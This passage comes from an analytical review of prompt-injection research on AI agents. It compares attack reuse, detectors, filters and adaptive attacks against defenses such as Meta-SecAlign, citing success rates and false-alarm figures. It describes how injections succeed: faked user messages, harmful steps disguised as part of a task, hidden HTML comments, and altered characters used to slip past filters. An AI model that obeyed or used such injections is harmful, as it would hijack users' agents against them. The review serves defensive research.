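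These rates are relevant to a defender who expects attackers to reuse proven attacks. They are weak evidence of how well a new idea would work, and no evidence about approaches that no participant tried.

### Carriers that fit many tasks but few models

Automated search can also produce carriers in ordinary language, as TAP did in the June 2026 AgentDojo study by Hofer and colleagues. TAP's reusable carriers remained effective in an unfamiliar domain on Qwen3-4B but not on GPT-5.

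The attacks may work across tasks because their wording doesn't mention the user's task. Most of the successful ones on Qwen3-4B were coercive, claiming authority or declaring the previous task over. Such wording works as well for a flight booking as for a bank transfer. TAP often found a successful coercive attack on its first attempt.

GPT-5 usually ignored commands of this kind and continued with the user's task. The attacks that succeeded looked like part of that task. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the injection resembled the bill's payment instructions. In another, the injection presented deleting a file as a required step before creating the calendar event the user wanted.

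An injection disguised as a bill is useful only when the agent expects a bill. Its carrier and payload are also hard to separate, because the attacker's bank account is both the goal and part of the disguise. If attackers generally have to blend in to beat stronger models, their attacks may be harder to retarget, even if they transfer better to other models. Hofer and colleagues' examples suggest this, but GPT-5 is only one model, and they didn't test whether the injections that succeeded against it would work with a new goal.

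Hofer and colleagues found that attacks don't carry over from small open models to frontier models, but they tested this only with GCG's strings, which look like random characters, and only from Qwen3-4B. Within the Qwen family, these strings kept some of their effect. The reusable ones succeeded 29.6% of the time on a 235-billion-parameter model and 22.3% on its reasoning version. TAP's plain-language carriers might have transferred better, but the researchers did not try moving them from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.

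The competition data partly fill this gap. Participants' attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B were written in readable language, and almost none worked on Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5. Hofer and colleagues also cite 95 attacks on Qwen that didn't work on any closed model. But Dziemian and colleagues published those 95 as a set that had failed to transfer, so the set can't be used to estimate how often transfer fails.

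### Reusing a strategy and rewriting the text

An attacker can also keep the idea behind an attack and write new text each time. PIMiner, a system presented in *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), does this automatically. It keeps a library with one file per strategy. Each file describes the strategy as a series of "structural moves (not surface text)" and lists the models and tasks it suits, examples that worked and conditions in which it fails.

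For each new case, one language model picks up to three promising strategies. Another writes an injection, checks whether it worked and revises it, making up to ten attempts. After each batch, a third model groups the successful injections by how they work, ignoring differences in wording, and updates the files.

Wang and colleagues trained PIMiner on four models, using 20 cases from AgentDojo and 20 from the second competition's scenarios for each. It ended up with seven strategies. Two of them accounted for about 80% of the recorded successes: presenting the harmful action as a required step in a procedure, and faking a new message from the user. Others were specific to one model. For example, all eight examples of a strategy that imitates a trusted person's saved note came from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

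They then tested it on other cases from the same two sources, counting a success if any of the ten attempts worked:

| Target model | Used in training | Competition scenarios | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | no | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The library clearly helps on models it wasn't built from, except Opus 4.5, where PIMiner succeeded in one of 21 competition scenarios and one of 30 AgentDojo cases. To isolate the library's contribution, Wang and colleagues gave its strategies to an older search method, PAIR, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks. PAIR's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%, or from about three of 21 cases to 11.

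A PIMiner strategy isn't a carrier, because the wording changes with each goal. The evidence also suggests that a strategy is of little use without the right wording. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their competition into 27 strategies, and 24 of them had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Knowing which strategy an attack used is therefore little help in predicting whether it will work.

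Another competition, the Security Arena, more directly suggests that wording matters. Participants submitted programs that attacked and defended agents running on one open model, gpt-oss-20b, in 21 scenarios the teams had not seen (*Adaptive Adversaries*, 2026). Three of the organizers analyze the 1,433 winning attacks in Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*. For about 9% of them, a nearly identical attack failed, sometimes because of a single word.

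Some attack strategies carried over between tasks in the Security Arena. Four types of argument, such as inventing a prior approval, made up 46% of the wins and worked in 14 of the 21 scenarios. The other six types were each concentrated in one scenario. One team's program recognized the public practice scenarios and built a specialized attack for each, and it fell at least 13 places in the ranking when the scenarios changed. Another team's program used a general list of mechanisms and rose at least 13 places.

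New attacks may also reuse wording from PIMiner's files, which include the full text of earlier successful injections. Wang and colleagues don't measure how much of that text the new attacks reuse, so part of the library's benefit could come from ordinary templates.

Even if every injection is new, a library changes what a new goal costs. Let L be the effort of building the library and s the effort of a search that uses it. Then K goals cost

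L + K × s,

which has the same form as the cost of a retargetable attack, C + K × c. The saving is smaller because s, a short search, is more work than c, a text substitution. PIMiner's training involved 160 cases with up to ten attempts each, so L was at most 1,600 attempts and s at most ten. For 100 new goals that makes no more than 2,600 attempts. AutoInject, at up to 260 queries for each, could need 26,000. The comparison is rough, because the two systems differ in their targets and success rates, and PIMiner also needs a capable model to write its attacks.

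## Filters and detectors built from known attacks

A known-string filter blocks repeat attacks by comparing incoming text with a list of recorded attacks or attack phrases. A retargetable attack has one part that changes with every goal and another that stays the same, so it matters which part the security team puts on the list.

### Whole attacks, payloads and carriers

Suppose attackers have 50 carriers and 1,000 payloads, and every carrier works with every payload. They can make 50,000 different attacks. A defender who has recorded 500 of these and blocks only exact copies stops 1% of them.

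The defender could use the same 500 records to build a list of the 50 carriers, which would cover all 50,000 attacks. If the records are a random sample, the chance that a given carrier appears in none of them is 0.98^500, or about 1 in 25,000. The defender almost certainly has an example of every carrier, but someone has to separate each carrier from its payload.

Then a 51st carrier makes possible 1,000 new attacks, none of them on the list. The list still covers 98% of possible attacks (50,000 of 51,000). But attackers who notice that the old carriers fail will switch to the new one, so the share of actual attacks that the filter blocks could fall to almost nothing.

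A list of payloads is harder to keep useful because an attacker can reword a payload without changing its goal, and because many payloads are plain requests that also occur in harmless text. The list works better when the goal requires something distinctive, such as the attacker's web address or account number.

A trained detector is a classifier that learns from examples of injected and clean text instead of using a list. It scores each new text and flags those above a threshold. It may detect a carrier that nobody has recorded, but it can also flag harmless text that resembles an attack, which a list of long, exact strings seldom does.

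### An unchanged carrier is a stable signature

Reuse can work against the attacker, because a retargetable attack keeps the same carrier string for every payload. Once a defender has identified that string, a single filter entry blocks the attack whatever its payload. A system such as PIMiner, which rewrites the attack for every goal, may leave no fixed string to record.

This can be expensive for the attacker. Suppose each carrier serves m goals before the filter blocks it. Then K goals need K/m carriers, and the total effort is

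(K/m) × C + K × c.

With the earlier figures of C = 200 hours, c = 0.1 hours and K = 100, an attacker who faces no filter needs 210 hours. If each carrier lasts for ten goals, the attacker needs 2,010 hours. If each lasts for only one, the attacker needs 20,010 hours, slightly more than with fixed attacks, so a fast enough filter can remove the whole advantage of retargeting.

Data from the web suggest that attackers reuse their wording. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses, plus some results from two search engines for internet-connected devices, and confirmed 15,387 injections. They grouped these into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections. Many were also old. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection in that copy. Khodayari and colleagues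 conclude that defenses aimed at the common templates could have an outsized effect.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code, for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, the pages where people report bugs and propose changes. Eleven were the same bait, which one account had posted in eleven repositories on one day. A filter that recorded the first would have caught the other ten.

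However, few of the people who wrote the web injections had much reason to evade a filter. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers, and about 80% of the injections in the main dataset came from the sites' own operators. An attacker with more at stake has several ways to evade a filter based on a list of carriers.

One way around a filter built from known attacks is to keep replacement carriers ready. Two of the carriers that Pasquini and colleagues made were equally effective but shared only 5% of their tokens, and making the second took only a new random seed. The cost formula counts the full C for each carrier, but an attacker who already has the search software and the data may need far less for the second. Sometimes disguising the existing attack is enough. Nakibly and Babo found an attacker who had filed the same malicious request twice, altering characters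 the second time to slip past filters.

Attacks carried in ordinary prose are hard to filter for a different reason, which is that a defender can't block their wording without also blocking honest text. On GitHub, the owner of a small game bot lets a coding agent implement users' feature requests. One user requested a new command that would also secretly give that user a million points. Nakibly and Babo point out that this attack works on any agent that treats a user's request as a specification. A filter that blocked feature requests would stop the attack, but it would also keep the agent from doing its job.

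A filter also comes too late if the first use does the damage. Triage agents, which sort and label new issues, read an issue as soon as someone opens it. A program can fill a carrier with a thousand payloads in seconds, so m may be large before anyone notices the first one. Discovery and repair can both take a long time. On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 GitHub attacks were still online and unchanged, including one from the previous December. Apple released protections against the Neural Exec carrier that worked on its devices five months after RSAC's report.

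### What a phrase search leaves out

The finding that 54 templates cover 95% of injections depends on how Khodayari and colleagues searched. Machine-learning detectors would have needed too much compute to run on more than a billion pages, so the team searched for 3,963 phrases instead. They built the list from known attack phrases in papers, blogs and industry reports, then added variants by swapping verbs, targets and identities. They reviewed all 31,206 matches and rejected about half, many of which came from tutorials or news articles about prompt injection.

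An injection was therefore counted only if it contained a phrase on the list. The survey also found that 99% of injections tried to override the model's task directly, which is to be expected from a search for override phrases. A Neural Exec carrier made of code fragments would probably match nothing. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because it may miss implicit, obfuscated, non-English and previously unseen injections. The 54 templates thus cover 95% of the injections that this search could find, but the share they cover of all injections on the web is unknown.

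Nakibly and Babo tried a similar list of 3,721 phrases on one month of GitHub text. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of them were false. The false matches included 53 cases of ordinary English, 29 security discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 tests of software that detects injections.

They then searched for hidden text instead of particular wording. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them. They found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI agents, including the 43 attacks, among 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. Most of the rest were messages from projects to their own agents. Some of the attacks were written to look like internal notes from the project, and nine included the names of the target agent's real tools or output fields, which the attackers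 must have looked up beforehand. A general phrase list is unlikely to contain the name of one project's output field, but a search for hidden text misses any attack in plain view.

Munirathinam measured how the same limitation affects a working filter. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested his own open-source tool, with only its handwritten patterns switched on, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections that he had not used to design it. The patterns caught 63% overall, but the rate depended on the kind of attack:

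| Kind of attack | Average caught | Range across tests |
|---|---|---|
| Open commands to override instructions | about 92% | 78.5–100% |
| Theft of data | about 99% | 95.8–100% |
| Subtle injections without override phrases | about 37% | 11.7–75.4% |

The tool did well at detecting data-theft attacks partly because they contain web addresses or account identifiers, which are usually part of the payload. It can therefore catch such an attack even if the carrier is new.

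Munirathinam describes the result for subtle injections as a structural ceiling of 35–45% for pattern matching. The average and several of the tests fit that ceiling, but the results range from 11.7% to 75.4%, which is too wide for a fixed limit. They also come from one set of patterns. A longer set would catch more, but it would probably also raise more false alarms, because subtle injections look like legitimate requests. The existing patterns already flagged 31.8% of the harmless requests in AgentHarm, a test set of tasks for agents.

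### Trained detectors on unfamiliar attacks

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors that have learned from many attacks cope better with new wording, using attacks that its own system had found. The system, also called MUZZLE, watches a web agent, picks a place on a page that the agent is likely to read, and writes and revises an injection until it works. No detector was running during the search, so the attacks were new to the detectors but not designed to evade them.

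The team inserted 79 of these injections into 31 recorded browser states, which gave 817 test cases, and added 109 clean states. They also gave the detectors the injections alone, without the page. These are five of the nine results:

| Detector | Injected pages flagged | Injections alone flagged | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.3% | 59.5% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 22.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
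| DataSentinel | 32.2% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 3.4% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 89.5% | 55.7% | 98.2% |

According to Syros and colleagues, all the detectors scored nearly perfectly in their developers' own evaluations. Here the first three offered the best trade-offs, but each caught less than a third of the injected pages. ProtectAI v2 caught most injected pages but also flagged nearly every clean one.

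The exact figures need some caution. The 817 cases reuse the same 79 injections, so they are far from independent. With only 109 clean pages, a measured false-alarm rate of 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. Llama Guard was built to recognize harmful content in general, and a polite request to add a collaborator to a project isn't harmful in itself. Still, the gap between near-perfect and 32% is too large for these problems to explain.

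DataSentinel uses known-answer detection, which gives a model a small test with a known answer along with the suspicious text and treats a wrong answer as a sign that the text has taken control. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods perform almost perfectly on existing attacks but catch as few as 1.5% of attacks designed to evade them. The text can influence the check because the checking model has to read it.

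Detectors can also fail on old attacks when the surrounding text changes. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 detectors on three test sets: BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with inserted attacks; AgentDojo; and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. For each set, he adjusted the detector's threshold to give false alarms on 1% of clean texts, then measured how many injections it caught:

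| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A team that chose its detector by the BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every injection in AgentDojo.

The form of the training examples seems to explain this. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the 62 attacks appeared inside a tool's output, PIGuard's detection rate was 52.1% for those in its training data and 55.8% for the others. A trained detector thus differs from a known-string filter, because training on an attack's words didn't help PIGuard detect them in a new setting. Horizon-Labs,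 which was trained on text resembling what agents read, did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and the test sets.

New carriers made less difference in these tests. Liu tried three of AgentDojo's handwritten templates and then five others. All six detectors that caught at least 60% of the first group caught more of the second. However, two of the five were variants of a template in the first group, and all five were the kind of open command that detectors usually train on. The test provides little evidence about learned carriers or injections that read like ordinary business text.

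*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left one family of attacks at a time out of a detector's training data, then tested the detector on that family. The detector caught 99.98% of these unfamiliar attacks on average, with no false alarms. But every family had the same goal, to make a chatbot reveal its developer's instructions, and a detector can learn to recognize that goal however the attack is delivered. Against a retargetable attack, it would have to recognize goals that attackers had not yet chosen when it was trained.

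### Describing the weakness instead of the attack

Computer security had a similar problem with ordinary malicious code. Early signatures matched a sequence of bytes from a known exploit. Attackers responded with polymorphic code, which encodes itself differently in every copy, so two copies do the same thing but share few bytes. Defenders then developed vulnerability-based signatures, which describe the inputs that can trigger a flaw, rather than the attacks that have already used it.

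For example, a program might reserve 256 bytes for a user name and write any longer name over neighboring memory. While an exploit signature lists the bytes of one attack, a vulnerability-based signature blocks every login message with a name longer than 256 bytes. It stops all exploits of this flaw, including those nobody has written yet, because they all need a name that long.

A list of carriers is better than a list of whole attacks, but it still covers only what attackers have already done, so the 51st carrier gets through. To block new carriers as well, defenders would need a description of all the text that can make a model follow a stranger's instructions. The user-name rule works because the program has a fixed limit that anyone can write down. Language models have no comparable limit because, as David C points out, they enforce no security boundary between instructions and other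 text in a prompt. Whether a passage takes control depends on the model, the task, the surrounding text and the passage's position. The same sentence may be a proper instruction when it comes from the user and an attack when it appears on a web page. The UK's cyber security agency advises caution about defenses that block phrases, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*.

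The nearest substitute is to measure a text's effect on the model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five methods that read a model's internal state, using 2,000 attacks on each of two open-weight models. It separated the attacks that the model obeyed from those it ignored, and rated each method by AUROC, the chance that the method scores a random attack higher than a random clean text. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

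PIShield, a classifier trained to distinguish injected prompts from clean ones, detected failed attacks better than successful ones. On the Qwen model, its AUROC was 0.898 for failed attacks and 0.637 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, detected successful attacks better, with an AUROC of 0.949 compared with 0.691 for failed ones. Both patterns also held on the second model, Gemma.

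Attention Tracker comes closer to a vulnerability-based signature because it responds to the loss of control, whatever the attack's wording. But it gives a statistical score, while the user-name rule is exact. It also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have. Gupta and Tembey, who work for a security company, adapted all five methods to a common format, so the scores may not reflect each method at its best.

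### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a detector that recognizes many new attacks can be impractical if it raises too many false alarms. Suppose one page in 100,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 60% of injections and flags 1% of clean pages. For every 100,000 pages, the expected numbers are

true alarms: 1 × 0.60 = 0.6
false alarms: 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000.

Fewer than one alarm in 1,600 is real. An agent that reads 100 pages a day would raise a false alarm about once a day and a real one about once every four and a half years.

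One in 100,000 is a realistic rate for the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages in their main dataset, or 0.8 in 100,000, and the true rate must be higher because their search missed some. Attacks on GitHub were much rarer, at about one in 3.3 million items. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 55,000 false alarms for every true one. The ratio is better for likely targets. Of the 43 attacks on GitHub, 19 were in repositories belonging to six well-known technology companies, whose agents presumably encounter attacks far more often than average.

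If one page in 100,000 contains an injection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0006%, or six in a million, for half the alarms to be real. Published tests are far too small to confirm a rate that low. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 clean AgentDojo outputs, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.9% would have about a 5% chance of also raising none. Confirming a rate of six in a million with 95% confidence would take about 500,000 clean pages without a false alarm.

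*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect in measured data. One detector had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879, but it raised 12.2 false alarms for each true one when attacks made up 2% of cases and its threshold was set to catch 80% of them. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

Nakibly and Babo used two OpenAI models in sequence to classify the hidden text in the GitHub data. After they removed text that came from the projects' own templates, 1,019 items remained that the second model had labeled as attacks. Manual review confirmed only 32 of these. The models had labeled the other 11 real attacks as attempts to steer what an agent writes, a milder category.

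Long documents make matters worse, because many detectors split a text into windows and flag the whole text if any window looks suspicious. With a false-alarm rate p per window and N independent windows, the rate for the document is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. If p, the false positive rate per window, is 1%, the detector flags 98% of clean documents of this length. To keep the false positive rate for the whole document at 1%, p would have to be about 0.0025%.

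The same thing happens within a task, since an agent reads several tool outputs and one false alarm can stop the whole task. In Liu's tests at default settings, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of clean AgentDojo outputs, which would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. One flagged output was a message confirming a password update.

People who write about security suffer most from false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, on text like its training data, but it flagged about a third of a set of harmless security-related prompts from public sources. Adding harmless examples that resembled attacks to the training data nearly solved the problem for similar examples, but the problem largely remained for the public prompts. No threshold gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while keeping false alarms on the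 public prompts to 10% or less.

### Where filters still help

Filters are good at stopping copied attacks. Someone who pastes a carrier found online into a web page, but can't modify it, will fail against any agent whose filter lists that carrier. Munirathinam's patterns caught 97.8% of the attacks in LLMail-Inject, a public collection in which most attacks are direct override commands. Such filters also need little compute. Nakibly and Babo's search for hidden text used no language model in its first stage and checked about 4,300 items per second on one laptop-class machine.

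The better trained detectors add some protection and raise few false alarms. At its default setting, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% of clean AgentDojo outputs and none of the clean τ-bench ones. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 58% to 79% of the injections in those benchmarks. The attacks were old and the attackers did not try to evade the detector, but many real attackers don't try to evade detectors either.

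A filter can also remove a place where attackers hide instructions, regardless of the carrier. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models. One small, fast model followed the injected instructions in 19% of them, but after the researchers removed all HTML comments, no model followed any. An attacker could put the injection in visible text instead, but a person might notice it. Removing comments also deletes the hidden messages that some projects use to coordinate their own agents.

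Detectors are useful for warning even when they aren't accurate enough to block. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an application that rejects every text with an injection also refuses tasks the model would have completed safely, so its system blocks a text only if it predicts that the model will obey the injection. A defender could still log the other detections for someone to review. A detector like PIShield, which is best at spotting failed attacks, suits this purpose because a failed attack still shows where someone has planted text and which carrier to add to the list.

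## Defenses that passed fixed tests and failed against new attacks

The injections that got past detectors in the MUZZLE tests were new but not designed to evade those detectors. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets a particular defense and keeps revising the attack until it gets through. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, usually written before the defense existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

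### Results by type of defense

All the attacks follow the same loop: propose some texts, score them, keep the best and use them to guide the next proposals. For most of the defenses meant for agents, Nasr and colleagues used a search in which one language model writes variations on earlier attempts and another rates the results from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The static attack was one of AgentDojo's handwritten templates. These are the results for two of the four models they tested:

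| Defense | Type | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | prompting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | prompting | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
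| PIGuard | filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | secret check | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Prompting defenses change only the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to mark which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Many successful injections presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before doing the user's task. Repeating the user's request does little against such an injection, because the agent treats the attacker's action as part of that request. A third prompting defense, RPO, uses an optimized prompt that is meant to stop jailbreaks, and attacks on it succeeded 98% of the time.

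Three of the 12 defenses train the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks, and StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. Against Meta-SecAlign, a later defense with the same aim as StruQ, the attack success rate rose from about 2% on the static AgentDojo test to 96% with adaptive attacks.

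Filters did somewhat better, especially PIGuard, but with either PIGuard or Protect AI running, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. The attacker's search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which most real attackers would not have.

DataSentinel and MELON both rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Nasr and colleagues evaded DataSentinel, the known-answer detector from the MUZZLE tests, every time while making the model do a different task from the one it had been given, with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from an injection. Against Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON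 works. With that information, it found injections that told the agent to act differently when summarizing, and success rose to 95%.

### What a static score of zero can hide

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed every time, even with no defense, so that test showed no difference among the seven defenses, or between any of them and no defense. The search attack's success rate ranged from 47% to 81%.

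Nasr and colleagues say that static attacks on the two prompting defenses succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. In their full results, the 1% rate appears only where Spotlighting protected Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. The search attack succeeded 99% of the time against that combination. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly helped even against static attacks, reducing their success rate from 30% to 28%.

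They also conclude that prompting defenses do no better than an undefended model. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. They believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but didn't test this.

Even a defense that withstands the search may not be robust. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking the same kinds of systems. In the 29 scenarios that both the search and the participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in each. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

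### How strong an attacker to assume

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defense works and has plenty of computing power. The first assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. They make the second because a test should measure the strength of the defense, not the attacker's lack of resources. Some security, such as cryptography, does depend on how much computation an attack needs, but there the amount is beyond any current technology. A defense that fails after a day on a cluster of GPUs doesn't provide comparable protection.

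One objection is that real attackers have limits. Someone who plants text on a web page usually can't read the agent's answers or a filter's confidence score, and 800 failed attempts on a live system would be easy to notice. The AutoInject paper raises part of this objection. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr rebuilt the search without access to the agent's answers, used a much smaller model to write the injections and limited the search to 260 attempts. It succeeded in 13.9% of AgentDojo's banking cases on GPT-5-nano. They changed several things at once, on a model that Nasr and colleagues had not tested, so the result doesn't show which limit matters most.

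Money is probably not much of a limit for attackers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, reproduced the search with cheaper models and estimate that all 80 AgentDojo cases would cost less than $200, or $2.50 each, even if every search used its full 800 attempts. Access is a more serious limit, but attackers can get around it by practicing on their own copy when the model is open or the product is on sale.

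The search attacks were also fixed attacks, since each search had one goal in one case. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches took a median of 13 to 46 attempts, depending on the defense. When a new search takes so few attempts, reusing an attack saves little, but reuse becomes more valuable as defenses improve and searches take longer. Reuse also weakens the objection about limits, because only one attacker needs to be well equipped.

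### How Meta-SecAlign learns which instruction to follow

Meta-SecAlign is a good defense to examine because its designers published the model and the training method, and several teams have since attacked it. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) add an input role to the chat template for untrusted text, separate from the user role that holds the user's request. They then train the model to follow instructions only from the trusted roles.

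Each training example combines two ordinary tasks. In one of their illustrations, the user asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the input names the dish but also contains a question about the origins of yoga. The wanted answer, y_w, is the recipe that the original model writes when the yoga question is absent. The unwanted answer, y_l, is what the original model writes when asked only about yoga. The training minimizes

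L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

where x is the input with the injection, π_θ the model in training, π_ref the original model and β a constant. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely, and the yoga answer less likely, than they were under the original model. This method is called direct preference optimization, or DPO.

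When the injected instruction always came at the end of the input during training, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's own request, so the model sometimes returned nothing and completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks. Moving half of the training injections to the beginning raised this to 84.5%.

In static tests of the finished 70-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, another test of agents that use tools. On a set of text tasks, static attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, but GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time using the defended model's own gradients. In a later revision of the paper, the team states that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

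A likely reason is that the training varied the payloads far more than the carriers. The payloads came from a large collection of instructions on many subjects. But 90% of the injections had no carrier, only a bare instruction at the beginning or end of the input, and the other 10% used a fake reply followed by a new instruction. A model trained this way could learn to ignore almost any request delivered in those forms and still obey one disguised as a required step in the user's task.

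### Seven successes in 32 trials

AutoInject provides a second measurement of the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model. It keeps a fixed instruction that contains the attacker's goal and learns only a suffix of up to 30 tokens to follow it. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr chose the two hardest user tasks and four hardest attack goals in each of AgentDojo's four domains, which makes 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 cases. They compared AutoInject with six handwritten templates:

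| Attack | Successes | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five templates | 0 of 32 | 0% | 0–10.7% |
| Tool Knowledge template | 1 of 32 | 3.12% | 0.6–15.7% |
| AutoInject | 7 of 32 | 21.88% | 11.0–38.8% |

A Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. For no successes in n trials, it runs from 0 to z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With n = 32, the upper end is 3.84 / 35.84, or 10.7%, so a template that never worked in this test could still work about one time in ten. Lowering the upper end to 1% would have required about 380 trials without a success.

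The intervals for AutoInject and the best template overlap, but both attacks ran on the same cases, and the difference between them is significant in a case-by-case test (p < 0.05). However, the efforts were unequal, because AutoInject could make up to 260 attempts per case, while each template was a single text.

The paper's main text identifies the fixed instruction as AgentDojo's plain direct instruction, but an appendix prints a longer template that imitates a message from the user. This discrepancy doesn't affect the result. Both templates scored 0% without the suffix, so the suffix must have made the difference in all seven cases.

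AutoInject's 22% success rate against Meta-SecAlign is much lower than the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached on the same model. Their search used a far more capable model to write the injections, made up to 800 attempts and had access to the agent's answers. Their cases also weren't selected for difficulty. Each figure describes one attacker on one set of cases, so neither is a general success rate against Meta-SecAlign.

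### Reusing a learned suffix

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr trained a separate suffix for each of those 32 cases, but they also tested whether a suffix could be reused. They trained suffixes on GPT-5-nano, using five banking cases, and then applied them unchanged in two tests. The first test paired a single attack goal with each of the 16 banking user tasks. The second used eight pairs of user task and attack goal, two from each domain, so six pairs came from domains not used in training.

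| Model attacked | One goal, 16 user tasks | Eight pairs across domains | User tasks completed on the eight pairs, without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (trained on) | – | 10.0% | 75.0% and 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 48.3% | 75.0% and 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 20.0% | 50.0% and 24.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% | 50.0% and 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% | 50.0% and 6.7% |

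The second test measures retargeting on an agent's actions, which earlier studies of learned carriers mostly left out. Some of the attacks still worked when the payload changed and the suffix stayed the same. The GPT-5-nano row is the clearest evidence because the model also stayed the same. Its 10.0% is close to the 11.5% AutoInject achieved on the full benchmark by running a new search for every pair, although eight pairs are too few for a firm comparison.

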